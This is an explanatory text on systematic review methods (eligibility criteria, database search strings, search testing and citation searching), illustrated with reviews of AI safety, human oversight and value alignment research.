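Labels are easy to check. Two screeners will rarely disagree about whether a word appears in an abstract, and another team can repeat the check years later. Using labels also keeps reviewers from deciding for an author what a paper is about. For a study of how researchers use the word "alignment", the label is the right criterion.

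For most other questions, labels leave out too much. Nascimento and colleagues required the word "safety" in the title, abstract or keywords, so a paper on avoiding collisions that never used the word could not qualify. They still had to remove papers that misused the terminology or mentioned the topic only as an example. (Most of the drop from 4,870 records to 59 papers had a duller cause. One database, which supplied 3,999 of the records, could not restrict its search to those fields.)

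Medical guidance favors defining treatments and study designs by their properties rather than their labels. McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues (2024), in *Defining the criteria for including studies*, point out that researchers use different labels for the same treatment and similar labels for different ones. Cochrane's standards in *Setting the eligibility criteria for including studies in the review* require authors to define study designs by their features. One of their examples is the label "double blind", which may not make clear who did not know which treatment the patients received. The protocol for a review of police partnerships, *Multiagency programmes with police as a partner for reducing radicalisation to violence*, follows this approach. It requires a comparison group outside the program, which may receive the usual service, an alternative program or nothing.

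Screening papers by property takes more work than screening by label, because screeners have to use more judgment and may not be able to tell from an abstract whether anyone could stop the system. A sensible compromise is to select papers by property and also record whether each one uses the label. The team can then check whether results differ between papers that use the label and those that don't.

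### How the 2026 review of AI safety cases set its criteria

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* combines both kinds of criterion. Its population is papers, and its intervention is methods for building safety cases. Its outcomes include a classification of claims, arguments and evidence that the review team set out to produce itself. This design suits a review of how people write safety cases, but it can't establish whether safety cases prevent harm.

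The context criterion largely determined which papers qualified. A paper had to link AI explicitly to safety cases, which a screener can verify by pointing to a sentence. The criteria also allowed safety cases from other fields if they were "clearly transferable to AI", which is a matter of opinion. Several of the 112 included studies don't explicitly target AI systems, but the team kept them because they set out principles of structured argument that people still use. That decision is reasonable, but a reader could not have predicted from the rule which older engineering papers would qualify.

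Another criterion used an ambiguous term. The team excluded "gray literature", which usually means work published outside journals and conference proceedings, yet 35 of the included studies are preprints, and a separate rule admitted regulatory documents and credible industry publications.

Older vocabulary also caused gaps in the search. Of the 123 papers that met the criteria, 41 came from the database search and the rest from following citations. The team then removed 11 for low quality and later added seven influential papers to its classification by hand, partly because several predate the current terminology.

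The team sorted papers by type of argument. For each type, one column listed papers that explicitly made that argument, and another, headed "Inferred mapping", listed papers whose content fitted the type but that did not use its name. The team acknowledges that such inferences make the classification more complete but invite bias unless the rules for them are explicit. Because the columns are separate, a skeptical reader can ignore the inferred entries.

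### Broad questions and unsettled concepts

Thomas and colleagues contrast a narrow review of aspirin after a stroke with a broad review of whether aspirin-type drugs prevent harmful blood clots in general. A broad review can test whether a result holds for different people and treatments, but it takes more work and can be hard to interpret. A narrow one is easier to manage and read, but it may find few studies, and reviewers could choose the scope to get the result they want.

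Reviewers also have to decide how much to combine, which is known as lumping or splitting. Cochrane EPOC's *How narrow or broad should EPOC reviews be?* (2017), a guide for reviews of how health care is organized, says this choice comes up frequently. Critics accuse broad reviews of mixing apples and oranges. Gene Glass, one of the inventors of meta-analysis, replied that comparing apples with apples is trivial. Thomas and colleagues separate the breadth of a review from the breadth of each analysis within it. For example, a Cochrane review of newer antidepressants for children and adolescents set out to estimate both the effect of the drugs as a group and the effect of each drug.

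Researchers can compare antidepressants on the same outcome because they all treat depression. "Oversight" covers stop buttons, audits and debates between models, which all involve checking in a loose sense but have no obvious comparison or outcome in common. Reviewers therefore need to separate the senses of the word before they decide how broad a question to ask about any of them.

A review team may not know all the senses of a term until it has looked at the literature. Thomas and colleagues say that authors generally can't write an answerable question without knowing some of the relevant studies, so a scoping review or mapping study often comes first. Kitchenham recommends one to help define the question, and Armstrong and colleagues note that a scoping review can inform a later systematic review, particularly on a very broad topic. For oversight, it would show which senses researchers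 use, how many studies cover each sense and what other names each has. If nobody has measured whether audits reduce harm, the team would find out before spending months on a review with no studies to include.

### A worked example: does human oversight make AI systems safer?

Operators, institutions and trainers can all oversee AI, and "safer" means something different for each kind of oversight. The question therefore splits into at least three questions that a review could answer.

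| | Operators | Institutions | Trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Does a person who can override an AI system reduce physical harm? | Do outside audits of hiring software reduce discrimination? | Does debate help people train models that behave as intended? |
| **Population** | AI systems whose errors can injure people | Companies that use AI to rank job applicants | Language models doing tasks that people can't judge unaided |
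| **Intervention** | A person who can override or stop the system during use | Regular audits by a body that can order changes | Training on human verdicts in debates between models |
| **Comparison** | The same system acting alone | Similar companies without such audits | The same model trained on human ratings of single answers |
| **Outcome** | Injuries, or errors that would cause them | Differences in rejection rates between equally qualified groups | False or harmful answers |
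| **Context** | Real use or realistic simulation | Real hiring | Experiments in which the researchers know the right answers |

A team that chooses the question about operators should list the other two in its protocol as excluded questions. Kitchenham describes how Staples and Niazi did this in a review of why organizations adopt a particular scheme for improving software development. They excluded six related questions, such as why organizations should adopt the scheme, and found that listing them improved their selection of papers.

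For the question about operators, a study would have to meet five criteria, whether or not its authors use the words "oversight" or "safety":

- **System:** a model trained on data makes the decisions or recommendations, and a wrong one could injure somebody.
- **Overseer:** while the system is running, a person can see what it is doing and can correct or stop it in time to prevent harm.
- **Comparison:** the researchers also studied the same system on similar tasks with nobody able to intervene.
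- **Outcome:** they measured injuries, or errors that would cause injuries in real use.
- **Setting:** the system was in real use or in a simulation with real people as overseers.

The outcome criterion needs a justification because McKenzie and colleagues say that outcomes should rarely determine eligibility. Researchers may leave out results they don't like, and excluding their studies would bias the review. McKenzie and colleagues allow an exception when people use the same intervention for different purposes. Human oversight qualifies, since organizations also use it to catch unfair decisions or to reassure customers. A study that measured injuries but didn't report them would still be eligible, and the team could ask the researchers for the figures.

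Suppose that volunteers in a driving simulator sit in a self-driving car, controlled by a trained model, as it approaches roadworks. They can brake or steer in half the runs, and their controls are disabled in the rest. The researchers count collisions, call the volunteers "fallback drivers" and never mention oversight. Nobody gets hurt, but the study qualifies because the volunteers can stop the car and the collisions would cause injuries on a real road. A criterion based on the label "oversight" would have excluded it. Related work does appear under other names. For example, Nascimento and colleagues put papers on driver fatigue and on the switch from assisted to automated driving in a category called "Human Factor".

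The other borderline case is a real one from the safety-case review. In a government pilot, a language model replaced one of the two people who score companies' bids for contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, the bid reviews were inconsistent 2.8% of the time with the AI and 3.0% with two people. The safety-case review argues that the new process is at least as "safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one. The team should exclude this study, though a screener might want to include it because a person works alongside an AI and the claim concerns safety. A bad score loses a company a contract and injures nobody, a person reviews the bids in both arrangements, and the outcome measured is inconsistency. The team could give the lack of an AI-only comparison as its reason for exclusion.

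A trial on a sample of papers would show whether screeners interpret "in time to prevent harm" in the same way.

### Registering the criteria and changing them openly

The team should put its question, definitions and criteria in the protocol and register it before searching. Otherwise, as Kitchenham argues, researchers' expectations could influence which studies they select. An ambiguous term makes it easy to do this without noticing. For example, a team that hopes to find a benefit from oversight could exclude a study in which bored drivers failed to prevent crashes by deciding that the study was about attention rather than oversight.

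Registering a review or publishing its protocol gives readers a dated public copy of the plan. Medical reviewers use a register called PROSPERO, which Thomas and colleagues tell authors to check for similar reviews before they start. The completed review *Multiagency programs with police as a partner for reducing radicalisation to violence* repeats its protocol's rule on comparison groups almost word for word in the past tense, so readers can see that the rule stayed the same.

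Teams can still change their criteria. Cochrane requires them to justify each change and forbids changes based on the studies' findings. Thomas and colleagues suggest asking what motivates a change, whether any study's results could have influenced it, and whether the team needs to revise its search or reconsider earlier decisions. They want authors to document protocol changes at the beginning of the methods section. A major change, such as splitting a broad review into several narrow ones, requires a new protocol for each resulting review.

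Suppose the review of operators finds only four eligible studies, plus a dozen ineligible ones about pilots who monitor conventional autopilots. The team might widen its first criterion to include any automatic system. It should record the date, the old and new wording, the reason, and whether anyone had already seen the studies' results. It would also need to search again without requiring a term for AI, and to reconsider the papers it had rejected under the old criterion. It should report its answer with and without the autopilot studies, for readers who doubt that pilots' experience applies to AI. If the team had expected so few studies, it could have put this fallback in the protocol from the start.

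## Building and testing a database search when words have several meanings

Medical review teams often leave the database search to a librarian, who first decides which parts of the question to search for. A typical search for a Cochrane review has three sets of terms, for the health condition, the treatment and the type of study. Librarians tend to leave out comparisons and outcomes, which many abstracts don't mention. For a complicated treatment, they may search for the treatment alone.

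Reviewers then list the words that authors might use for each concept. In the review of human operators, the person who can stop an AI system might be an "operator", a "supervisor", a "safety driver" or a "human in the loop". However long the list is, the search finds only papers that use one of those words. Medical librarians therefore also search by the subject headings that indexers assign to papers.

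### Subject headings

MEDLINE, the main database of medical papers, uses Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), a controlled vocabulary maintained by the US National Library of Medicine. Human indexers used to assign the headings. Software now assigns most of them, and people check some of its choices. Each heading stands for one concept. Papers on matching strands of DNA get the heading Sequence Alignment, and papers on crooked bones get Bone Malalignment. A librarian can therefore search for one topic without retrieving the other, even if every abstract uses only the word "alignment".

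MeSH also arranges its headings in a hierarchy, which helps with synonyms. Librarians can "explode" a heading to include all the narrower headings beneath it. Karimi and colleagues show that exploding Acupuncture Therapy also retrieves papers on electroacupuncture and on moxibustion, in which practitioners burn dried mugwort near the skin.

Headings are less useful for new subjects because a concept may not get one for years. Cochrane (2024), in a technical supplement to its handbook, notes that MeSH introduced "Systematic Review" as a publication type only in 2019. The library then added it to older records. Because of such revisions, the same search can also return different papers a few years later. Librarians therefore search for ordinary words as well as headings.

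Computer scientists have no index as dependable as MeSH. Authors who publish with the Association for Computing Machinery choose subject categories for their own papers, so two authors may classify similar work differently. Inspec, a database for physics, engineering and computing, has a thesaurus, but few reviewers rely on it. *Identifying relevant studies in software engineering* (Zhang, Babar and Tell, 2011) looked at 26 reviews that used database searches and found that 24 had searched IEEE Xplore, an engineering publisher's library, but only eight had searched Inspec.

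Scopus, a large general database, assigns papers to broad subject areas, but limiting a search to one area can exclude relevant papers. In *How Good Are My Search Strings?*, Tran, Börstler and colleagues (2022) describe a search for reviews about the quality of software tests. They limited it to computer science and missed seven papers that Scopus had put under engineering, business or other subjects. Even if Scopus classified every paper correctly, its subject areas would not separate the senses of "alignment", because value alignment and domain alignment are both computer science topics.

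### A medical subject with a hundred names

Medicine has a similar problem with knowledge translation, which means getting research findings into everyday health care, for example by persuading doctors to follow a new guideline. American nurses called it "research utilization", Canadians called it "knowledge transfer", and some Australians wrote of the "know-do gap". Few database subject headings covered the topic.

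McKibbon, Lokker and colleagues (2010), in *A cross-sectional study of the number and frequency of terms*, collected 100 names for knowledge translation and closely related terms from publications, librarians and experts. Separately, two of the researchers read all 2,603 original and review articles that 12 health journals published in 2006 and classified 581 as knowledge translation, whatever terms the articles used. A program then searched for the 100 terms in the titles and abstracts of the 2,594 articles in MEDLINE.

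Fifty-four of the terms never appeared, including "knowledge translation". (The list also includes "impact", which seems unlikely to be missing from so many medical abstracts, so the exact count may be wrong.) The other terms were either rare or too common to be useful. "Implementation" was one of the best terms for telling the two groups of articles apart, yet it appeared in only 5.4% of the knowledge translation articles and 1.6% of the others. By those figures, a search for it would have found about 31 of the 579 relevant articles in MEDLINE, along with 32 irrelevant ones.

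*Search filters can find some but not all knowledge translation articles* (2012) tested combinations of search words on the same set of articles. The most sensitive combinations found 83% to 94% of the relevant articles, but also returned about half of the irrelevant ones. Searchers could get fewer irrelevant results by using AND to add a topic such as smoking cessation.

McMaster University's *Search Filters for Knowledge Translation (KT) in CINAHL* gives `therapeutic* OR evaluation OR patient* OR polic*` as the most sensitive general filter for CINAHL, a nursing database. None of these words means knowledge translation. The filter found 63% of the relevant articles with a precision of 30%. The published figures imply that about 23% of all the articles searched were relevant, so the filter was only slightly better than picking articles at random.

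Other teams used more names or accepted fewer. *Use of social network analysis methods to study professional advice and performance*, a systematic review, compiled 253 terms from six sources. *How Do Clinicians Learn About Knowledge Translation?* searched Google for nine common names, one at a time.

Some researchers tried to change the vocabulary instead. One group set up a wiki of terms and definitions, and *Towards a common terminology* proposed a simplified framework for the field. McKibbon and colleagues point to a precedent in drowning research, where experts met under the World Health Organization and agreed on a definition. Such an agreement makes future papers easier to find, but reviewers still have to use the old terms to search for older papers.

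### Words that relevant papers leave out

Authors often omit a word because their readers would take it for granted, as software engineers would with "software". An earlier review of software testing required that word in the title, abstract or keywords. Tran and colleagues found 31 potentially relevant papers from the same period that didn't contain it, and they call "AND software" an unnecessary excluder.

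Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, had the same trouble with the main term in their question. They wanted studies of people using AI in industries where failures can kill or seriously injure people. In pilot searches, requiring the terms "safety critical" and "industry" excluded too many relevant papers. The team believed that most authors named their own industry, such as healthcare, or no industry at all. For example, a radiologist testing tumor-detection software has no particular reason to call a hospital a safety-critical industry.

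Bach and colleagues therefore replaced the phrase with the broader search terms "safety" OR "safe" OR "trust", then checked each paper's industry by hand to decide whether to include it. Of the 640 records they retrieved, 24 met their criteria, and 17 of those were about healthcare.

The rest of their search was stricter. It combined seven groups of words with AND, including one each for AI, people and interaction. To select empirical studies, it also required "finding" or "result", and one of "method", "tool", "technique" or "practice". Each group can exclude relevant papers. If each group matched 90% of relevant papers, independently of the others, only 0.9⁷, or 48%, would match all seven. Real matches are not independent, so this is only a rough illustration, but it shows why librarians prefer to search for few concepts.

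The search may also have influenced one of the review's findings. Bach and colleagues asked what authors call the interaction between people and AI, and 13 of the 24 papers used "interaction", "collaboration" or both. But the search could only find papers containing at least one of seven words, including those two. It would have missed a paper that used only "handover" to describe what happens between a car and its driver. The team relied on pilot searches and reported no test set, so the number of papers it missed is unknown.

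### Fields, phrases and proximity

Librarians can also limit a search to certain parts of a record. In Ovid, a common interface to MEDLINE, adding .ti. to a term limits the search to titles, .tw. covers titles and abstracts, and .mp. adds the subject headings. Searching full texts would find more papers on AI alignment, but also any paper containing a phrase such as "a budget in alignment with the plan". Reviewers usually search titles, abstracts and keywords.

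Quotation marks make the database look for an exact phrase. Searching for "value alignment" in quotation marks excludes most papers on DNA, but it can also miss a paper about "aligning AI with human values". A proximity operator is more flexible because it finds two words within a set distance of each other, usually in either order. The operator's syntax and the way distance is counted vary between databases. Here, NEAR/4 allows up to four other words between the two terms.

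### A worked example: value alignment

Suppose a team wants papers on making AI systems act according to human values or preferences, but not papers on sequence, image or domain alignment. The abstracts of the 12 invented papers below have already matched a list of AI terms, and the team now searches the titles.

| | Title | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Value alignment for household robots | Yes |
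| 2 | Aligning language models with human values | Yes |
| 3 | Aligning image generators with human values | Yes |
| 4 | Does value alignment survive a change of domain? | Yes |
| 5 | Machine ethics for care robots | Yes |
| 6 | Learning human preferences from choices between robot actions | Yes |
| 7 | Neural networks for protein sequence alignment | No |
| 8 | Deep learning for image alignment in brain scans with missing pixel values | No |
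| 9 | Domain alignment for medical AI when lab values differ between hospitals | No |
| 10 | Aligning AI strategy with business value | No |
| 11 | Predicting human preferences for films with machine learning | No |
| 12 | Robots that check wheel alignment | No |

The team starts with align* and then tries to improve the results.

| Search | Papers found | Relevant papers | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
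| align* | 9 | 4 | 67% | 44% |
| align* AND value* | 7 | 4 | 67% | 57% |
| align* NEAR/4 value* | 5 | 4 | 67% | 80% |
| Previous line OR "human preferences" | 7 | 5 | 83% | 71% |
| Previous line OR "machine ethics" | 8 | 6 | 100% | 75% |
| align* NOT (sequence OR image OR domain) | 4 | 2 | 33% | 50% |

Adding value* with AND removes the papers on proteins and wheels but keeps those on brain scans and hospital data, because "value" can also mean a number. In a larger collection, it would also exclude papers on aligning AI with human "intentions" or "goals".

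The proximity operator removes both papers about numbers, since "alignment" and "values" are far apart in their titles. A narrower setting, NEAR/2, would lose papers 2 and 3, where four words separate "aligning" from "values", and a wider one, NEAR/5, would bring back the paper on hospital data. The business paper gets through at NEAR/4 because its title has the same structure as the relevant titles, so a screener has to reject it.

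Adding "human preferences" to the search finds a relevant paper that never mentions alignment, but also an irrelevant one about films. In a real database, the term would probably return many studies of shopping and entertainment. Adding "machine ethics" finds the last relevant paper and no irrelevant ones in this test, but a real search would also return philosophy papers debating whether a machine can be a moral agent.

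Using NOT to exclude three unwanted meanings gives the worst result in the table. It removes the papers on proteins, brain scans and hospital data, but also the relevant papers on image generators and on a change of domain. Excluding whole phrases, such as NOT "domain alignment", would keep both. But abstracts are longer than titles, and one might well say that value alignment should not be confused with domain alignment, in which case NOT would remove that paper too.

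Cochrane advises reviewers to avoid NOT where possible. A team that can't manage without it could run the search both ways and read a sample of the records that NOT removes. In this example it isn't needed, because the proximity operator has already dealt with all three unwanted meanings. The finished search, with the AI terms restored, is:

`((align* NEAR/4 value*) OR "human preferences" OR "machine ethics") AND ("artificial intelligence" OR AI OR "machine learning" OR "language model*" OR robot*)`

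The AI terms carry the same risk as "software" did, since a paper on "reward learning" for "agents" might contain none of them.

### Peer review with PRESS

A second librarian should check the search before the team relies on it. The usual guide is PRESS (Peer Review of Electronic Search Strategies), and Canada's Drug Agency (CDA-AMC) publishes its questions in the *PRESS 2015 Evidence-Based Checklist*. Lefebvre and Duffy summarize a survey in which most experts thought the check should happen once the MEDLINE search was ready. The team can then correct mistakes before it adapts the search to other databases.

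The checklist has six parts:

- **Translation of the question:** whether the search matches the question, and whether it includes too many or too few concepts.
- **Operators:** whether AND, OR and the brackets are correct, whether NOT could exclude something by accident, and whether a proximity operator would be more precise than AND.
- **Subject headings:** whether any are missing, too broad or too narrow, and whether each concept has both headings and ordinary words.
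- **Text words:** whether the search covers synonyms, antonyms and spelling variants, and cuts word stems in the right place.
- **Spelling and syntax:** whether there are typing errors, symbols from another database's system or lines that the final search never uses.
- **Limits and filters:** whether restrictions such as language or date suit the question.

Mistakes of this kind are easy to overlook. Karimi and colleagues print an example acupuncture search containing the line accupunct$, with a double c, which finds only papers that make the same spelling mistake.

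PRESS is less helpful with ambiguous words. One of its questions covers abbreviations that bring in irrelevant material, as "AI" would in MEDLINE, where it can also stand for artificial insemination. Another covers keywords that are too broad. But none deals directly with ordinary words that have several meanings. A librarian who has never heard of domain alignment is unlikely to notice the problem by reading the search, and is more likely to find it by running the search and looking at the results.

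### Testing a search on known papers

Zhang and colleagues proposed a way to measure a search instead of relying on an expert's opinion of it. It has five steps:

1. Choose the journals and conferences where relevant papers are most likely to appear, and the databases to search.
2. Read through everything those journals and conferences published in a set period, and collect the relevant papers. These form the test set, or quasi-gold standard.
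3. Write the search, either from the team's own knowledge or by counting which words are most frequent in the test set.
4. Run it in the databases.
5. Calculate what share of the test set it found. If the share is too low, go back to step 3.

They call this share quasi-sensitivity:

**Quasi-sensitivity = (test-set papers that the search found ÷ all papers in the test set) × 100%**

They suggest a minimum recall of 70–80%, depending on the topic. The range comes from a scale, based on medical reviews, that rates a search as acceptable if its recall is 72–80% and its precision is 15–25%.

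Zhang and colleagues tried the method on two published reviews. For the one on systematic reviews in software engineering, they began with the search software AND systematic AND review. It missed seven of the 20 papers in the test set, mostly from when systematic reviews were new to the field. Some of these were called "surveys". The revised search accepted "survey" and "literature search" as alternatives to "review", and words such as "structured" and "exhaustive" for "systematic".

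The other review was about global software development, in which teams in different countries work on the same program. Its original search used phrases such as "global software engineering", which appeared in none of the 52 test papers. A doctoral student counted the words in those papers and wrote a new search that allowed "global" and "software development" to appear separately. It also added words for empirical research, such as "interview" and "survey".

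| Search | Test set found | Records | Relevant papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews, first version | 13 of 20 (65%) | 253 | 28 |
| Systematic reviews, revised | 17 of 20 (85%) | 657 | 34 |
| Global development, original | 21 of 52 (40%) | 387 | 59 |
| Global development, revised | 38 of 52 (73%) | 2,404 | 150 |

The changes were much more worthwhile for the global development team, which had to screen about 22 additional records for each new relevant paper, compared with 67 in the review of systematic reviews. Both revised searches met the threshold for recall, but their precision was only about 5% and 6%, well below the "acceptable" range. Zhang and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off for a more complete review.

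The percentages probably make the revised searches look better than they are, because the researchers used the same papers to improve each search and to score it. A student who takes search words from 52 papers will find more of those 52. Zhang and colleagues mention that a team could use separate sets of papers for the two purposes, although this requires a larger collection. Small test sets also give imprecise estimates. Even if the 20 papers had been a random sample of all the relevant ones, finding 17 of them would be consistent with a true recall from about 62% to 97%.

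### A test set with only one meaning

A larger problem is that a team chooses its test set based on what it already thinks the topic is. Suppose the value alignment team uses papers 1 to 4, which it already knows and which all use the word "alignment". The search align* NEAR/4 value* finds all four, so its quasi-sensitivity is 100% and the team would stop revising it under this method. Its true recall is 67%, because it misses the papers on machine ethics and human preferences. Adding more papers of the same kind to the test set would make the result look more certain without revealing the gap.

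Tran and colleagues give the same warning about test sets that come from an informal database search. If researchers collect the papers with the words they later use in the real search, recall will probably be 100% and will mean very little. The choice of test set made a large difference in Tran and colleagues' own study, where the first search found 33% of 58 reviews of software testing in general but 62% of the 13 that fitted their narrower question.

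Their remedy is a diverse test set, with papers from different research communities, publishers, authors and years. Somebody who did not design the search should help to choose the papers. Reading whole journals, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, avoids dependence on particular words, but the team still chooses the journals. For value alignment, a team could ask a roboticist, a philosopher and a language-model researcher for ten papers each, then calculate recall separately for each group. A search that found 27 of the 30 papers would have 90% recall overall, but only 70% for the philosopher's papers if all three missing papers came from that list.

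Tran and colleagues also recommend finding out why the search missed each paper, whatever the overall score. If the author used another name for the topic, the team can add that name to the search, but new words won't help find a paper that isn't in the database.

### Ranked search

All of these searches are Boolean, so a paper either matches or doesn't, and the team has to screen every match. Web search engines rank their results instead. In a simple version, a paper scores higher if it uses the search terms often and those terms are rare in other papers. A search for alignment, human values and preferences would put a paper that mentions all three near the top and one about wheel alignment near the bottom.

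In 2010, Karimi and colleagues tested ranked searching for medical reviews and concluded that it could not replace Boolean searching where high recall was essential. A ranked list doesn't show how many relevant papers remain further down. Boolean searches are also easier to repeat and correct, because a librarian can usually see which search term caused a paper to be included or excluded.

Ranking the results of a Boolean search put the papers most likely to be relevant first, which helped the team judge the search and revise it sooner. If several papers near the top of a list for value alignment were about proteins, for example, the search would clearly need work.

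Those experiments predate search engines that use language models to compare meanings as well as words. Such engines should be better at distinguishing human values from pixel values, but a team using one still has to decide how many results to read. Cochrane reports that reviewers who search the web have stopped after anywhere from 100 to 500 results.

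## Finding papers without keywords: citations, experts and grey literature

A paper on "reward learning" might never use the word "alignment" but still cite papers that do. Reviewers can find it by checking which papers cite the alignment papers they already have. They can also ask experts, or search for work published outside journals and conferences.

### Wohlin's procedure

Kitchenham's guidelines begin with database searches and recommend reference lists as an addition. Wohlin (2014), in *Guidelines for Snowballing in Systematic Literature Studies and a Replication*, complains that most software engineering reviews stop before the addition, and proposes starting with citations instead. Software engineers call this snowballing. The procedure has four steps:

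1. **Choose a starting set.** The reviewer looks for candidates, for example in Google Scholar, which doesn't favor one publisher, and keeps those that meet the eligibility criteria. The set should cover different communities, publishers, years and authors.
2. **Go backward.** The reviewer checks the reference list of each paper in the set and crosses out anything too old, of the wrong type or already examined. The titles, journals and authors of the remaining papers give some idea of their relevance, and so does the passage that cites them. If a paper still looks promising, the reviewer reads its abstract and then as much of the text as necessary.
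3. **Go forward.** The reviewer looks up later papers that cite those in the set, and judges them in much the same way.
4. **Repeat.** The newly included papers become the set for the next round. When a round adds nothing, the reviewer stops and asks the authors of the included papers whether anything is missing. If they name a new paper that qualifies, the rounds start again.

A paper has to meet the eligibility criteria before the reviewer follows its citations. Otherwise, a paper included by mistake could bring in several more that the reviewer later has to remove.

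Citation searching can find papers that a keyword search misses because they use unusual terms. Wohlin describes a review of software teams in different countries in which the database search missed a paper on "cross-continent" development, but citation searching found it.

### A test on 11 papers

Wohlin tested the procedure by asking whether a company can predict the effort a software project will need as accurately from other companies' data as from its own, a question two independent teams had already reviewed. He found the first candidate papers by searching Google Scholar for a few words from the question.

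| Step | Candidates | Papers included |
|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 13 | 3 |
| Round 1 | 25 | 7 |
| Round 2 | 223 | 1 |
| Round 3 | 33 | 0 |
| **Total** | **294** | **11 (3.7%)** |

Nine of the 11 papers were also in both earlier reviews. Wohlin examined 38 papers in detail, while the earlier teams examined 24 and 38, so the work was roughly comparable. Wohlin could judge most of the other candidates by glancing at the title or date, but warns against being too strict with titles, because that would have excluded five of the 11 papers.

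This was an easy test. The papers were so closely connected that any one of them would have led to all the others. Wohlin had also read the original study 6 to 12 months earlier and remembered roughly how many papers to expect. The three starting papers had an author in common, which Wohlin admits was far from perfect. If another group had worked on the same problem with no citations linking its papers to these, the procedure would have stopped at the same point and missed that group's work.

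### Reviews that found most of their sources elsewhere

Citations can matter more when a subject crosses several fields. *Effectiveness and efficiency of search methods in systematic reviews of complex evidence* (Greenhalgh and Peacock, 2005) traced where the 495 sources came from in a review of how new ways of organizing services spread through health care. The review covered 13 research traditions.

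The team found only 30% of its sources through its planned method of searching 15 databases and reading through 32 journals. It found 51% by following citations and 24% through personal knowledge or contacts. These figures add up to more than 100% because the categories overlap. A team member heard about one major review in a coffee queue, from somebody who didn't know about the project.

| Method | Time spent | Average time per useful source |
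|---|---|---|
| Following later citations | About a day | 15 minutes |
| Searching databases | About two weeks | 40 minutes |
| Reading through journals | A month | 9 hours |

The team could not time its checks of reference lists because it did them while reading the papers. Greenhalgh and Peacock contrast their experience with Cochrane reviews of treatments, where searching four standard databases would find most of the good studies and searching 26 more added only 2.4% of trials. They conclude that reviews of complex evidence can't rely on planned searches alone, however many databases they cover. But their audit recorded how the team first found each source, so it doesn't show how many of the sources that planned searches missed would have been found with a better search string.

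Experts also contributed a large share of the sources in *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of documents that classify the risks of AI. Its team screened 17,288 records from databases, citation searching and an initial round of expert advice, and included 43 documents. Between May 2024 and December 2025, experts suggested another 122, of which 31 qualified. Those 31 make up 42% of the 74 documents now included. About a quarter of the later suggestions qualified, compared with one in 400 of the original records. Some of the 31 may have been too new for the original search to find, and experts are likely to recommend work from their own field.

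### The TARCiS recommendations

Medical researchers are more cautious than Wohlin about starting with citations. For *Guidance on terminology, application, and reporting of citation searching* (2024), Hirt, Nordhausen and colleagues surveyed 27 experts over four rounds and published ten recommendations, known as the TARCiS statement. They recommend the term "citation searching" because authors use "snowballing" both for the whole method and for parts of it, such as checking reference lists.

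Reviewers should seriously consider citation searching in both directions when a topic is hard to search for, for example because its concepts are unclear, its terminology is inconsistent or its vocabulary overlaps with unrelated subjects. All three apply to AI safety. The experts don't specifically recommend citation searching for an easier topic with a thorough database search. A team can still check the reference lists of its included papers, and if these contain relevant papers that the database search missed, the search probably needs work.

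Teams should start the citation search from every eligible paper in their database results, and consider another round whenever it leads to new eligible papers. The experts suggest using two citation indexes if possible, because no single index covers everything, and removing duplicates before screening. They also want reviewers to report the starting papers, the indexes, the direction and date of each search, and the number of rounds.

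The ninth recommendation is not to rely on citation searching alone in any review that aims to find everything, which conflicts with Wohlin's approach. Most attempts to reproduce published reviews with citation searching alone missed some of the included papers. Wohlin's successful test is an exception, but Wohlin also recommends combining methods for the best coverage. The medical advice seems safer for a subject as scattered as AI safety.

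The evidence for citation searching is favorable but limited. Hirt and colleagues collected 47 studies of the method, and 45 of them found that it added something, though a single extra paper might be enough to count. An earlier review, *A comparison of results of empirical studies of supplementary search techniques*, relied on case studies and found that researchers had not tested most of the claimed advantages and disadvantages in practice.

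### The starting papers and the meaning of safety

Citation searching can find papers regardless of the terms they use, but it depends on which papers authors cite. Authors mostly cite work they know, which often comes from their own community.

Suppose 150 papers fit a broad definition of AI safety. Sixty are about unintended behavior in learning systems, 50 about discrimination and 40 about safety engineering, and no paper cites one from another group. A team that starts with the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues finds only the 60 on unintended behavior. Another team starts with a study of biased hiring software and finds only the 50 on discrimination. Both teams can truthfully report that they followed citations until they found no new papers, but their recall is 40% and 33%, and their reviews of "AI safety" share no papers.

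Real communities are less isolated than this, although safety and ethics researchers mostly co-author papers within their own group. Wohlin suggests that a team may have missed a cluster, and should try a new search with synonyms, if the number of new papers doesn't fall from round to round or if the included papers rarely cite each other. Neither sign would appear in the invented example, because a search that started in one group would run out of new papers, and the papers it found would cite each other.

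The best protection is to include at least one starting paper for each sense of the word that the review covers. To do this, the team has to know the senses beforehand. Each choice can also make a large difference when there are only a few starting papers (*AI Safety for Everyone* had 11).

A paper that cites several communities can also lead reviewers from one to another. Fearnley and Habli's article on concept creep discusses engineering standards, social injustice and existential risk, so its references lead to work on all three. But a review of experiments would exclude the article, and under Wohlin's rules the team would then ignore its references. Hirt and colleagues are more flexible and let reviewers start from other relevant documents too, such as earlier reviews of the topic, if a database search finds very few eligible papers.

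Following the citations to a famous paper can take as much screening as a large database search. No paper in Wohlin's test had more than 74 relevant citations, but "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", published in 2015, had more than 6,000 by 2022.

### CSET's clusters of AI safety research

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used citations on a much larger scale. Its Map of Science divided the research literature into clusters of papers linked by citations. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, looked for clusters on robustness, interpretability (understanding how a model works) and reward learning, in which a system learns its goal from people instead of receiving a fixed one. They worked in four steps:

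1. They took the three areas and a list of search terms from overviews of AI safety. They discarded terms that were too broad, such as "distributional shift", which researchers use in many areas of machine learning.
2. They listed the clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained one of their terms and at least half the papers were about AI. There were 42.
3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept the 13 that seemed to be about a safety topic.
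4. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of these, and dropped clusters in which less than 40% of papers seemed relevant. Eight remained.

Keywords only have to match some of the papers in a cluster, so a cluster could qualify even if 95% of its papers used other words. The manual checks also removed topics that matched a term in the wrong sense. For example, one of the robustness terms was "error correction", which probably explains why the list included work on spelling correction.

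| Area | Clusters | Papers | Estimated share relevant, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79–96% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79–86% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 56–81% |

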